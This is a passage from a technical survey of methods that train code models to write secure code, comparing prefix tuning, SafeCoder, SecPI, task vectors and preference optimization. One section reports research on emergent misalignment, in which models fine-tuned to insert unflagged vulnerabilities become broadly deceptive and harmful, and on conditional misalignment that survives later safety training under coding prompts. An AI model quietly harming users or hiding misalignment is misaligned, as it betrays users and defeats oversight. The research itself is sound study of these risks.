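He and Vechev also tested 16 variations of the mailing-list scenario, with changes such as added misspellings, a different database library or an unsafe function inserted before the code to be completed. The secure prefix kept a 100% security rate in all of them. These were mild changes to one scenario, for a weakness with 184 training pairs. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) later tested SVEN with hostile prompts. SVEN's gains were smaller and less consistent on weaknesses missing from the training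 data.

### The cost in working code

He and Vechev conclude that SVEN "accurately preserves" functional correctness. They base this on HumanEval scores:

| CodeGen size | Tries per problem | No prefix | Secure prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 1 | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| 2.7B | 1 | 14.0% | 11.7% |
| 2.7B | 10 | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| 2.7B | 100 | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| 6.1B | 1 | 18.6% | 16.9% |

With 100 tries per problem, the claim holds up well. With one try, CodeGen-2.7B loses about a sixth of its successes, so it is hard to say that its performance is preserved. The drop is 2.3 percentage points, or about four problems, so its exact size doesn't mean much, but all three CodeGen models got worse. The single-try figure also best matches how people use code completion. Of the two other models He and Vechev tried, SantaCoder fell slightly, from 13.8% to 13.2%, and InCoder rose from 15.7% to 16.8%.

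The vulnerable prefix also lowered the 2.7B model's score, to 12.5%, so part of the loss probably comes from attaching any trained prefix and has little to do with writing safer code.

More seriously, HumanEval and the 18 scenarios are separate tests, so neither score measures whether the secure programs work. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* raises this concern, citing Fu and colleagues' finding that prefix tuning may make generated code less functional.

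### Which parts of the design matter

He and Vechev varied the design one piece at a time on CodeGen-2.7B. Raising the contrastive weight from 0.25 to 4 made the code more secure without hurting HumanEval performance. Above 4, security stayed good but functional correctness got much worse. With a KL weight below 1.6, the model stayed secure but solved fewer problems than the original. Above 1.6, the prefix was too constrained to control security. The published settings are therefore a compromise between security and correctness for this one model, and other models needed KL weights of up to 3.2.

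Of the masks compared, marking every token in the program as changed worked worst. Masking by line or by character did better, and mixing the two did best. This supports the idea that the useful information in a fix is in the few tokens that changed. Later fine-tuning methods dropped the prefix but kept the token mask.

Finally, they tried replacing the prefix with words. Putting the comment "The following code is secure" before the prompt had no effect on security. Fine-tuning the whole model with such comments also failed to control security, and it destroyed functional correctness. The fine-tuning result is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, because it covers one training setup on a very small dataset.

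The finding that a plain comment asking for secure code didn't help was probably right for CodeGen, which continues code and isn't trained to follow instructions. It doesn't hold for most current models, since a one-sentence reminder helped three of the four that Wu and colleagues tested it on. Much of the original case for a trained prefix was that asking didn't work, which is no longer true for the strongest models.

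### Prefixes on newer models

SVEN was tested on CodeGen, InCoder and SantaCoder, which date from around 2022. CodeGen-2.7B solves about one in seven HumanEval problems on its first try, so SVEN's results are little evidence about models that have already learned most of the safe functions but fail to use them. Researchers have since trained security prefixes on newer models, but mostly as baselines for other methods.

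Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, compared SVEN with six general methods that train a small number of parameters, on eight models of 1 to 16 billion parameters. The six included plain prefix tuning, which uses the standard language-modelling loss, and *prompt tuning*, a simpler method that adds trained vectors only at the model's input. They trained on about 140,000 Python programs that had passed security checks, and measured the share of all outputs that compiled and were cleared by static analyzers. On CodeLlama-7B, the baseline scored 55.1%, SVEN 68.3%, plain prefix tuning 68.9% and prompt tuning 71.8%. Prompt tuning beat SVEN on all eight models and plain prefix tuning beat it on six, often by less than two points.

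If this is right, SVEN's special losses may matter less than its prefix. But the comparison isn't clean, because Lee and colleagues say all the methods used identical data, and a collection of secure programs has no vulnerable versions for the contrastive loss to work on. The main figures are also supposed to pool six sampling temperatures, but averaging the separate figures for the CodeLlama baseline gives 61.7%, well above the main figure of 55.1%. Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence.

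Lee and colleagues also disagree with He and Vechev about temperature. He and Vechev found that the secure prefix worked better at lower temperatures, reaching 100% in all but two scenarios at 0.1. Lee and colleagues found that higher temperatures helped nearly every method, including SVEN, and they attribute this to the model trying rarer and safer patterns. The two studies used different tasks and data, and nobody seems to have settled which result is typical.

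Lee and colleagues excluded newer model families such as Qwen2.5-Coder, partly because the training software did not support them well. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* fills some of that gap. Its experiments trained SVEN on models from 2023 and 2024 and measured correctness and security on the same programs, using 17 CodeGuard+ tasks and 100 completions for each:

| Model | pass@1 | Security rate | Joint rate |
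|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 88.8 → 87.3% | 75.9 → 86.8% | 66.5 → 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.2 → 75.1% | 77.1 → 80.8% | 60.0 → 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 82.9 → 68.0% | 69.4 → 80.9% | 57.6 → 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 87.8 → 91.5% | 76.5 → 82.4% | 66.1 → 75.5% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 89.4 → 84.0% | 67.9 → 87.0% | 61.2 → 69.4% |

The prefix still helps on most of these models, though by much less than the 33 points He and Vechev reported. The security rate alone is misleading. On the smallest model, the prefix raised that rate by 11.5 points but broke so much code that the share of programs that were both secure and working fell by 8.2 points.

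The most recent models with published prefix results are Qwen3 and Gemma 3, both from 2025. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* reports SVEN results for two sizes of each, in C++, Java and Python. On average, 64.0% of the outputs were safe with a trained prefix, against 33.9% when the models were only asked for secure code in the prompt. The prefix did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and language, but its results varied widely, from 19.7% for Qwen3-8B to 92.2% for Gemma-3-4B, both in C++. In Java, Qwen3-8B did far worse with the prefix (21.1%) than with the prompt alone (51.4%).

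Those averages somewhat overstate how well the prefixes work. The training examples came from the same dataset as the test questions, and the scores came from a small language model fine-tuned to classify code as safe or unsafe, with no check that the programs worked. Even so, a method that needs no training did better, scoring 91.2%. It asks a language model which CWEs the task is likely to involve and adds their official descriptions to the prompt.

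*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) also points out that learned prefixes require access to the model, so people who use a hosted coding agent can't attach one. A company could train a prefix for its own model, as He and Vechev proposed, but none of these experiments used a model larger than 16 billion parameters. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 study found that simply asking six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for secure code raised their average share of safe outputs from 21.8% to 84.3%, which leaves much less for a prefix to improve.

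## Fine-tuning on secure and vulnerable code

A company that trains its own model can change the weights so that the model writes safer code by default, without a prefix. SafeCoder (He et al., 2024) was designed to do this during *instruction tuning*, the stage of supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. Like SVEN, it uses a token mask and treats vulnerable code as a counterexample, but it drops the prefixes and protects the model's ordinary abilities in a different way.

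### SafeCoder's two losses

Each security sample consists of an instruction, a secure program and a vulnerable program. One instruction asks for a Python function that generates a key for RSA, a widely used encryption method. The two answers differ in one number:

```python
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)  # vulnerable
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)  # fixed
```

RSA keys should have at least 2048 bits, so the first version has inadequate encryption strength (CWE-326). SafeCoder compares the two programs token by token and sets the mask *m* to 1 only where they differ, which here is the key size. Most samples have larger changes. The average program in the GitHub data has 367 tokens, and the change covers about 9% of them.

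On the secure program, SafeCoder uses the same masked language-modelling loss as SVEN, but without a prefix. On the vulnerable program *o*, written for the instruction *i*, it uses an *unlikelihood loss*, which falls as the model gives the masked tokens less probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m^{\text{vul}}_t \log\big(1 - P(o^{\text{vul}}_t \mid o^{\text{vul}}_{<t}, i)\big)$$

Suppose each key size is a single token, and after `bits=` the model gives 2048 a probability of 0.3 and 1024 a probability of 0.6. The first loss is −ln 0.3, or 1.20, and the second is −ln(1 − 0.6), or 0.92, for a total of 2.12. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the total drops to 0.16. The rest of the function adds nothing to either loss.

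Probabilities add up to 1, so making 2048 more likely already leaves less for 1024. The unlikelihood loss matters more when there are several plausible continuations. If 2048 has probability 0.5, the first loss is 0.69 whether the other half goes to 1024 or to 4096, which is also safe. The unlikelihood loss is 0.69 if the other half goes to 1024 and zero if it goes to 4096.

With the unlikelihood loss, the gradient on a penalized token's raw score is proportional to the token's probability *p*, so the penalty fades as the token becomes less likely. Reversing the sign of the ordinary loss would be a cruder penalty. Its gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it would push hardest on tokens that are already very unlikely, and the loss would have no lower bound.

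When a fix only adds code, the comparison marks no tokens in the vulnerable version, so the unlikelihood loss is zero. SVEN's line masks avoided this problem.

### Mixing security with ordinary training

SVEN protects general ability by penalizing drift from the original model. SafeCoder instead continues to train on standard instruction data. Each training step draws a random sample from a pool that combines this data with the security samples. The step uses the two masked losses for a security sample and the ordinary loss on the whole answer for a standard one. The standard data consisted of 33,000 coding tasks for the coding models and 18,000 real chats for the general-purpose ones.

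Some weaknesses have very few examples, so SafeCoder also oversamples. It duplicates samples at random until each combination of CWE and programming language has at least 20 (for coding models) or 40 (for general-purpose models). In repeated runs on StarCoder-1B, oversampling raised the average security rate and made it vary less between runs, but raising the minimum above 20 helped little more. Even after oversampling, the standard data was 5 or 12 times as large as the security data.

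The disadvantage of mixing is that the security data must be added during instruction tuning. He et al. say SafeCoder does not cover models that have already been instruction-tuned, which are the ones most people can download.

### Original results

He et al. tested six models on 60 short scenarios, with 100 programs per scenario, and used CodeQL to check the programs that compiled. They fully fine-tuned the smaller models and used LoRA for the 7-billion-parameter ones. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add a correction to them.

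| Model | Security rate before tuning | Standard tuning | With SafeCoder | HumanEval pass@1, standard → SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4 → 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7 → 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8 → 35.9% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3 → 46.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3 → 11.8% |
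| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2 → 33.7% |

SafeCoder raised the security rate by an average of 26 points over standard tuning, and by more in some scenarios. For example, StarCoder-1B never wrote a safe JavaScript function for returning a requested file before or after standard tuning, but always did with SafeCoder. Standard tuning alone raised the share of programs that safely loaded YAML files (a common configuration format) from about a third to all of them. But it lowered the share of safe links among those that open in a new tab from 98.9% to 14.1%, while SafeCoder raised it to 100%.

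He et al. call the result "security-for-free". The loss in correctness was small, but HumanEval pass@1 fell for all six models, by 1.6 points on average. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, four models hardly changed, one lost 2.7 points and one gained 5.6. As with SVEN, the evaluation measured correctness and security separately, and later re-tests that measured both together found smaller gains.

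The masks and the unlikelihood loss both seem to improve security. Removing the masks lowered the security rate from 92.1% to 79.9% for StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 80.3% for Phi-2. Removing the unlikelihood loss lowered it to 87.0% and 79.0%, respectively. HumanEval scores barely changed in either case, so the counterexamples improved security with almost no loss of functional correctness.

He and colleagues also compared SafeCoder with a version of SVEN that trained all the weights on the same data. They tried eight settings for the penalty that keeps SVEN close to the original model. The settings that made the code more secure also tended to make it less correct, while SafeCoder did well on both. This makes sense because the original model is insecure, so staying close to it partly works against the security training.

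SafeCoder improved security much less on weaknesses that were not in its training data. Across 15 such scenarios, the security rate rose by 9.7 points for Mistral-7B, fell by 4.0 for StarCoder-1B, and changed by about a point or less for CodeLlama-7B and Phi-2.

### Training on secure code alone

A simpler approach is to train on fixed code with the ordinary loss, without masks or vulnerable examples. *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2024) did this with CodeGen2-7B and CodeLlama-7B, using 14,622 C and C++ files from 4,900 commits that fixed vulnerabilities. It used CodeQL to grade the models' output on 52 scenarios. The share of secure output rose by at most about 6 percentage points in C and 5 in C++. CodeGen2, for example, went from 56% to 62.4% secure.

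That is a small improvement for far more data than SafeCoder used, although the tasks and models differ. The improvement is probably small because most of a repaired file is unrelated to the repair, and the ordinary loss gives those tokens the same weight as the fix. Li and colleagues' experiments with smaller units of code support this. Functions and blocks worked better than whole files, but single lines did worse, perhaps because a line without its surroundings doesn't show when the safe code is needed.

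Li and colleagues found that larger training sets also helped, with CodeGen2 rising from 62.5% to 79.2% in C. They report 62.4% elsewhere for the same model and language, which is hard to reconcile with this increase, so the direction of the trend is more credible than its size. Security training caused no significant loss on a C++ version of HumanEval.

Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, report a much larger effect. They used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, then compared the tuned models with three kinds of prompt. The measure was the total severity of the findings, mainly from CodeQL, in four languages. Averaged over the four models, the reductions were:

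| Method | Reduction in severity |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on secure code | 80% |
| Asking the model to write its own security instructions first | 59% |
| Giving it a checklist of secure practices | 43% |
| Showing it insecure code to avoid | 22% |

The fine-tuning result has a large caveat because the models were trained on handwritten secure answers to the same ten scenarios used to test them, so they had effectively seen the answers. Even with this advantage, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored lower in Python (83%) than GPT-4.1 prompted with self-written instructions (88%). Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues also found that fixes often introduced new weaknesses, especially poor input validation (CWE-20) in input-checking code that the model had added.

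Putting insecure code in the prompt was the weakest method, although training on the same kind of code helped SafeCoder. During training, a masked loss can penalize exactly the tokens that make the code unsafe. With prompting, the model has to infer which part of the example is wrong, and the prompt also contains a lot of insecure code, which the model tends to continue.

### SecPI and reasoning models

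*Reasoning models* write out a long chain of thought before they answer. SafeCoder's samples don't include a chain of thought, so they are a poor fit for these models. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) trains a reasoning model to consider security in its chain of thought even when the user doesn't mention it.

They started with a tenth of KodCode, a large public set of programming problems, and had a language model pick out those where a plausible solution could contain a vulnerability. This left 1,327 problems, all in Python. They then gave each problem to DeepSeek R1, the teacher, with a prompt that told it to list the CWEs that might apply, draft the code, and revise it to prevent them. For training, they removed the security prompt. The target model saw only the plain task *I* and learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning *r* and solution *s*:

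$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(r, s \mid I)$$

Training uses the ordinary loss, without masks or vulnerable examples. The model learns to behave as though the security prompt were always there. The whole process cost less than $100 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues used one answer per problem and left selecting the better answers to future work, so some of the training programs may be wrong or insecure.

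Four open models were tested on CWEval, whose tests run the code, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming problems. Three are "distilled" models, meaning they had already been trained on R1's output.

| Model | Joint rate, plain prompt | With the security prompt, no training | After SecPI, plain prompt | LiveCodeBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% | 60.7% | 62.2% | 59.4 → 52.6% |
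| Qwen 32B, distilled | 46.9% | 48.1% | 54.1% | 53.2 → 55.3% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 29.6% | 32.9% | 37.1% | 52.0 → 45.0% |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 40.8% | 46.7% | 49.2% | 53.8 → 55.3% |

These results are more persuasive than SafeCoder's because they count only programs that both work and survive an attack. SecPI raised the share of such programs by 9.3 points on average. But the same carefully written security prompt raised it by 5.7 points in the untrained models, so training added only about 3.6 points beyond prompting. For QwQ, the strongest of the four models, training added 1.5 points. The trained models do have the practical advantage that users don't have to supply the prompt.

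On BaxBench, where the model must write a complete web server backend, the gains were only 1.6 to 3.6 points, and QwQ reached 22.0%. The models needed separate training on the benchmark's format before they could produce enough working programs to measure.

Two models also lost about seven points on LiveCodeBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that QwQ forgets more because it learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which may make later fine-tuning more harmful. But the distilled Qwen 14B lost just as much, so this can't be the whole explanation. The evaluation used only one answer per problem, so part of the difference may be noise.

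A prompt that named the exact CWEs to avoid worked best on the untrained QwQ. But when the teacher used that prompt to write its reasoning, the model trained on that reasoning did much worse than one trained with the standard SecPI prompt. The teacher had been given the CWEs, so its reasoning contained no examples of finding them. Training on problems with no obvious security risk still raised QwQ's joint rate by 7.6 points when they resembled practical programming, but competition-style puzzles lowered it by 2.3.

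SecPI's training in Python also improved results in C, C++, JavaScript and Go. Wang and colleagues report that training only on injection flaws helped QwQ with memory safety, and vice versa. The sizes of those gains are unclear because the published table lists 73.3% of programs as both working and secure, but only 51.3% of working programs as secure. The first figure can't be higher than the second, so the two rows may be swapped.

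### Adding and subtracting weights

*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* introduces SecVecCoder, which fine-tunes two copies of a model and combines the changes in their weights. One copy learns to prefer secure code and the other vulnerable code. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives two *task vectors*, τ<sub>sec</sub> and τ<sub>vul</sub>, and the final model is

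$$W = W_{\text{base}} + \tau_{\text{sec}} - 1.5\,\tau_{\text{vul}}$$

For example, if a weight starts at 1.0, rises to 1.2 in the secure copy and falls to 0.9 in the vulnerable one, both changes increase the final weight, which is 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 1.35.

Ordinary fine-tuning on each half of the data doesn't work as well, because the two copies mostly learn the same things, such as the style of the training programs. If the weight rises to 1.2 in one copy and 1.15 in the other, the changes nearly cancel and the final value is 0.975. The researchers measured this overlap with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, the two task vectors had similarities between 0.33 and 0.77. SecVecCoder therefore uses the preference training from *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, the paper that introduced DiSCo. This training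 concentrates on the tokens that differ between the secure and vulnerable versions, and it produced vectors with similarities between −0.73 and 0.03.

The training data was SVEN's 803 pairs. On the same 17 CodeGuard+ tasks as in the prefix comparison, the joint rates were:

| Model | Original | SafeCoder | SecVecCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 66.5% | 77.9% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.0% | 75.3% | 96.0% |
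| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 57.6% | 69.4% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 66.1% | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 61.2% | 64.5% | 74.8% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 58.2% | 68.0% | 70.6% |

SecVecCoder did best on five of the six models, needed at most 1.8 GPU-hours of training, and doesn't noticeably slow the model down. Removing the vulnerable vector lowered the score by 11.1 points on average, more than the 8.0 points lost by removing the secure one, which again suggests that vulnerable examples contain useful information. The comparison with other methods somewhat favours SecVecCoder, because the researchers chose the multiplier of 1.5 after seeing results on the same 17 tasks.

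### When vulnerable code becomes the target

SafeCoder makes vulnerable code less likely. Training a model to produce such code can make it harmful well beyond programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on answers that contained security vulnerabilities, and the models began to give toxic and harmful responses to ordinary questions. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

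*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reproduces one of the training examples, in which the user wants a program that fetches alerts from a web address if it is on an approved list. The assistant supplies the pattern `https://[\w-]+.mycompany.com` for the check. The assistant doesn't mention that the program only compares the start of the address with the pattern, so `https://a.mycompany.com.evil.example` would also pass.

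The control experiments suggest that the missing warning matters and that vulnerable code alone doesn't cause the effect. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models didn't become misaligned when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. One reading is that the model learns to act like an assistant that quietly harms its user. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found the largest increase in misalignment, 23.1 points, on a test of deception. This result fits that reading but doesn't prove it.

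Later work has looked for the cause inside the model. According to *Follow the Gradient*, a 2026 study found that different harmful datasets push models towards a shared internal representation of general misalignment. The study argued that this broad change is more stable and reaches a lower training loss than learning only the narrow behaviour, which may make it easier for training to find. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that datasets of bad medical, sports and financial advice cluster together, well away from insecure code, which complicates this explanation.

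The effect also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested models from 4 to 671 billion parameters and found that those with better initial alignment tended to deteriorate more. It also cites a 2025 result that found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after the same kind of training.

Further training may hide the misalignment without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers. Misalignment almost disappeared on the eight standard questions, but it remained on two of them when the system prompt was about coding, as a coding assistant's normally would be.

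A secure-code dataset can include vulnerable programs labelled as good answers. Over a third of DiSCo's "secure" programs, for example, still had findings before revision, and supervised fine-tuning on them would have taught the model to write similar code. Such accidental errors may be less harmful than a dataset made entirely of hidden flaws, but they provide the same kind of training signal. SecVecCoder deliberately trains a copy of the model to prefer vulnerable code, then subtracts the resulting change. If that copy also becomes misaligned, the subtraction might remove misalignment from the final model or have some other side effect, but the paper reports no test of this.

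A brief search found no test of whether SafeCoder's unlikelihood loss causes emergent misalignment. One reason to expect that it doesn't is that the loss lowers the probability of vulnerable code. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, He and colleagues found that SafeCoder changed scores by at most three points in either direction compared with standard tuning, with almost no change on average. In the GPT-4o replication, misalignment on TruthfulQA rose by 19.5 points. SafeCoder's small changes are mildly reassuring, but its models had at most 7 billion parameters, and a multiple-choice test wouldn't reveal misalignment that appears only under a coding prompt.

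## Preference training from vulnerability fixes

SafeCoder uses separate losses for the fixed and vulnerable programs, whereas preference training combines both programs in a single loss that falls as the model favours the fixed one more strongly. Preference training also comes after instruction tuning, so it works on finished chat models, which SafeCoder does not cover.

In the published comparisons, direct preference optimization (DPO) does almost no better than supervised fine-tuning on the secure programs alone. A localized form of DPO reduces security findings further, but somewhat less of the resulting code works. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) nevertheless describes the move from supervised fine-tuning to DPO, and then to the localized form, as "a progression in precision".

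### The DPO loss

DPO trains on a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻. It compares the model in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, with a frozen copy of the model it started from, π<sub>ref</sub>:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

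Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant the researcher chooses. Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began, and the margin is the difference between the two logarithms.

At the start of training, the two copies are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the fixed program about four times as likely (a log ratio of 1.4) and the vulnerable one about half as likely (−0.6). The margin is then 2, and with β = 0.1 the loss is −ln σ(0.2), or about 0.60. The odds of the fixed program against the vulnerable one have risen more than sevenfold, but the loss has fallen only slightly, and its gradient with respect to the margin is still 90% of its initial value.

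Log ratios of −3 and −5 also give a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.60, even though the fixed program has become 20 times less likely. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three possible answers. The original model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.3, the rejected one 0.2 and a third answer, absent from the data, 0.5. A model that changes these to 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero. In a security task, the third answer could be a program with a different flaw, or one that doesn't work.

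Yin and colleagues saw something similar in practice when they tracked the probabilities of answers while training three small models on pairs chosen for correctness or efficiency. DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer, but lowered the rejected one more. The preferred answer became less likely even in models already fine-tuned on it. They didn't track these probabilities for security pairs.

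### Where the signal falls in a pair

A program's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the margin can be divided among the parts of the program. Take the cross-site scripting fix again, where `markupsafe.escape(await self.content)` replaces `await self.content`. These invented log ratios would produce the margin of 2:

| Part of the function | Fixed version | Vulnerable version | Contribution to margin |
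|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to `content =` | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| The rest of the changed line | 1.6 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| The final `return` line | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.4 | −0.6 | 2.0 |

The two versions are identical up to and including `content =`, so each token in this part has the same context and the same log ratio in both. These log ratios cancel exactly throughout training, so DPO doesn't need a token mask for this part of the program.

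The `return` line is also the same in both versions, but the model predicts it after different code, so its log ratios can differ. Training can then increase the margin by changing the probability of a line unrelated to security. The same applies to `await self.content` inside the new call.

The amount that cancels depends on where the two programs first differ. If the fix also imports a library at the top of the file, as in HexaCoder's pairs, almost the whole program comes after that point and stays in the loss.

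Two answers written independently usually diverge within a few tokens. Differences in variable names, comments, error handling and length then affect the margin along with differences in security. If the secure answers tend to be longer, the model can lower its loss by writing longer programs, even if they are no more secure.

An answer generated independently of the vulnerable one may also be safe only because it skips the part of the task that creates the risk. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) describes a task that asks for a program that lists the files in a directory. The vulnerable answer puts the user's text into a system command. Another answer runs a fixed example command, which the analyzer doesn't flag but which doesn't teach the model how to handle a directory name safely. ProSec therefore asks the model to repair its vulnerable answer and uses the repair as the preferred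 one.

### How ProSec trains

Xu and colleagues keep a repair only if it parses and the analyzer reports nothing. They also discard near-duplicates and repairs in which the model replaced code with a note such as "remain unchanged".

Training on these pairs alone teaches the model to add the fix everywhere. If a call to a sanitizing function appears only in preferred answers, the model may start to use it in programs that just print text to a terminal. ProSec therefore adds a second set of pairs, built from ordinary coding requests, in which the model's normal answer is preferred and the security repair is rejected. Because the same repaired program is preferred for one request and rejected for another, the model has to learn when the fix is appropriate.

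To choose the ordinary pairs, Xu and colleagues first train a trial model on the security pairs for 1,000 steps, saving a copy every 100 steps. They look for ordinary answers that become less probable as the related repair becomes more probable, since those are the answers that security training damages. They keep the two most affected answers for each security pair, then drop the least affected fifth of what remains.

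The default loss is SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and averages over tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is a target margin. Dividing by length removes the direct advantage of a longer or shorter answer, but the tokens that both answers share before their first difference no longer cancel exactly. If the fix has 110 tokens and the vulnerable version has 100, each of these shared tokens has a weight of β(1/110 − 1/100), or about −0.0009β. A token that appears only in the fix has a weight of about 0.0091β. The loss therefore slightly penalizes each token in the shared opening, and a long function can have many of them.

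### ProSec's original results

Xu and colleagues tested ProSec on 694 CyberSecEval tasks in five languages. For comparison, they trained the same models with the same kind of loss on SafeCoder's data. The last two columns give pass@1 on multilingual versions of HumanEval and MBPP.

| Model | Preference data | Vulnerable outputs | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | none | 50.6% | 32.4% | 40.5% |
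| | SafeCoder | 44.7% | 28.9% | 41.8% |
| | ProSec | 33.5% | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | none | 52.0% | 24.9% | 34.5% |
| | SafeCoder | 40.3% | 27.8% | 35.3% |
| | ProSec | 26.0% | 29.0% | 39.9% |

ProSec reports in its abstract that its models are 25.2% to 35.4% more secure, which is the relative drop in vulnerable outputs compared with SafeCoder's data. The absolute difference is 11 to 14 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from languages other than Python. On Python, CodeLlama produced vulnerable outputs at almost the same rate with either dataset (20.0% with ProSec and 19.7% with SafeCoder).

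ProSec's dataset is also about seven times larger than SafeCoder's. When Xu and colleagues cut it to the same size, ProSec kept about half of its advantage on Phi-3-mini, so both the kind of data and the amount seem to matter.

ProSec also lowered the rate of vulnerable outputs on three other models, by 7 to 12 points. For Phi-4-mini, almost all of the improvement was in C and C++, and the rates in Java, JavaScript and Python changed by about a point or less.

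The ordinary pairs were essential for preserving the model's ability to write working code. On a smaller sample of the tasks, a model trained with only a tenth of them wrote vulnerable code 5.9% of the time, the best security result in the paper, but its pass@1 fell from 42.8% before training to 15.3%. A model trained with seven tenths of them wrote vulnerable code 25.6% of the time and had a pass@1 of 45.1%.

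Xu and colleagues also tried other losses on the same pairs. DPO reduced Phi-3-mini's share of vulnerable outputs from 40.8% to 34.7%, and SimPO reduced it to 25.4%. They had searched extensively for good settings only for SimPO, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two.

The benchmark's grader resembles the analyzer that selected ProSec's training data, since both come from the same line of work. ProSec's scores therefore have the same weakness as those of DiSCo and SafeCoder. Phi-3-mini without ProSec training produced fewer vulnerable outputs than ProSec (19.4% against 25.0%) when it could revise its code up to ten times using the analyzer's reports. However, it needed five attempts to come close to ProSec's rate, and every request required an analyzer run.

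### Localized Preference Optimization

DPO and SimPO treat all tokens that don't cancel in the same way. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* introduced Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), which applies SafeCoder's idea of a token mask to a preference loss. The paper trains models on DiSCo in two stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to write a short security note followed by the secure program. The note names a CWE, describes the issue and explains why one version would be vulnerable and the other safe.

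The second stage uses the pairs. A standard text-comparison library finds the tokens that appear in only one of the two programs, and the masks *m*⁺ and *m*⁻ mark those tokens. The preference part of the loss uses only them:

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\sum_t m^+_t \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\sum_t m^-_t \log \pi_\theta(y^-_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPO}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - \gamma) - \alpha\sum_t (1-m^+_t)\log \pi_\theta(y^+_t)$$

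Each probability is conditional on the prompt, the note and the preceding code. The last term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the secure program's unmarked tokens. Saqib and colleagues added it because the model could otherwise reduce the preference loss by writing code that is incoherent or doesn't parse, and analyzers may classify such code as secure.

With β set to 10, γ to 5.4 and α to 0.05, the preference part is hard to satisfy. On average, the masks cover 26.1% of the tokens in a secure program and 15.6% in an insecure one. Even if the model gave every marked secure token a probability of 1, the typical probability of the marked insecure tokens would have to fall to about 3% for Δ to reach the target.

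Comparing the text of two programs doesn't show which differences matter for security. In one DiSCo example, the insecure program fetches a web page with an outdated encryption protocol and no certificate check. The secure version fixes both problems, but it also adds a timeout, a status check and an error handler that prints a message and returns nothing. The mask covers all of these changes, so the loss rewards the error handler along with the certificate check. The insecure program would also crash, because the function it calls doesn't accept one of the arguments.

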